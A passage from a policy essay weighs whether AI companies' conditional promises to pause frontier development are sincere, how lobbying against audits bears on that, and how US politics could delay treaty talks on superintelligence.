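The public is probably more opposed to superintelligence than Congress is, judging by the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll. But it is much easier to oppose superintelligence in a survey than to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres or several years without better AI. Polls that described those consequences would be a better guide to whether a treaty could survive an election.

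### Do the companies' promises cost them anything?

Many critics doubt that the companies mean it when they promise to stop if everyone else verifiably stops. A company loses nothing by making this promise until everyone else does stop. If it saw a 5% chance of that, its expected loss from the promise would be a twentieth of its loss from a pause. In the meantime, it could enjoy a reputation for caution.

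Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading companies could in theory slow their own progress at any time. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), proposed in June, as a test, that the company with the best model should stop using it to develop more advanced AI and give everyone else access to it. Anthropic was doing the opposite. Howard doesn't want AI to slow down at all, and his rule would let rivals catch up with the leader, but it shows that a company could give something up without waiting for a treaty. Internet Governance Project's *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause* (2026) also rejects the case for slowing down, because earlier warnings of extinction and mass unemployment have not come true.

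Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, made a more concrete complaint about lobbying. He accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to argue the opposite. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that resists state-mandated audits will struggle to convince anyone that it would welcome Chinese inspectors under a treaty.

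The companies can reasonably defend making their promises conditional. If stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful, a sincere company should promise to stop only if others do. Anthropic says that a pause by one laboratory would change little except who is in front. And OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, without waiting for its rivals.

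The wording of a conditional promise therefore can't show whether a company is sincere, because an insincere company would use the same words. Its actions before the condition is met are better evidence. A company that wanted a verified pause could let outside engineers test monitoring equipment in one of its data centres now, and could support compulsory audits. Anthropic has made a start by promising to research verification and help build the systems a pause would need, and outsiders will be able to see whether it keeps that promise.

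### When could talks begin?

This support would help only if it moved the American government, which has mostly resisted. In early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Two weeks later, Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A verified Chinese offer to stop would answer Bessent's argument but not Trump's objection, which would apply even to a treaty that worked.

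Trump has changed course on AI before, and he agreed to a dialogue with Xi within days of that speech. A president can also move much faster than Congress, as the Iran deal showed. But if serious talks had to wait for the next president, they could not begin before late January 2029. On the assumptions used above, the chance of a working agreement in time would then fall to zero if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and to a little under 40% if it would otherwise arrive in 2033.
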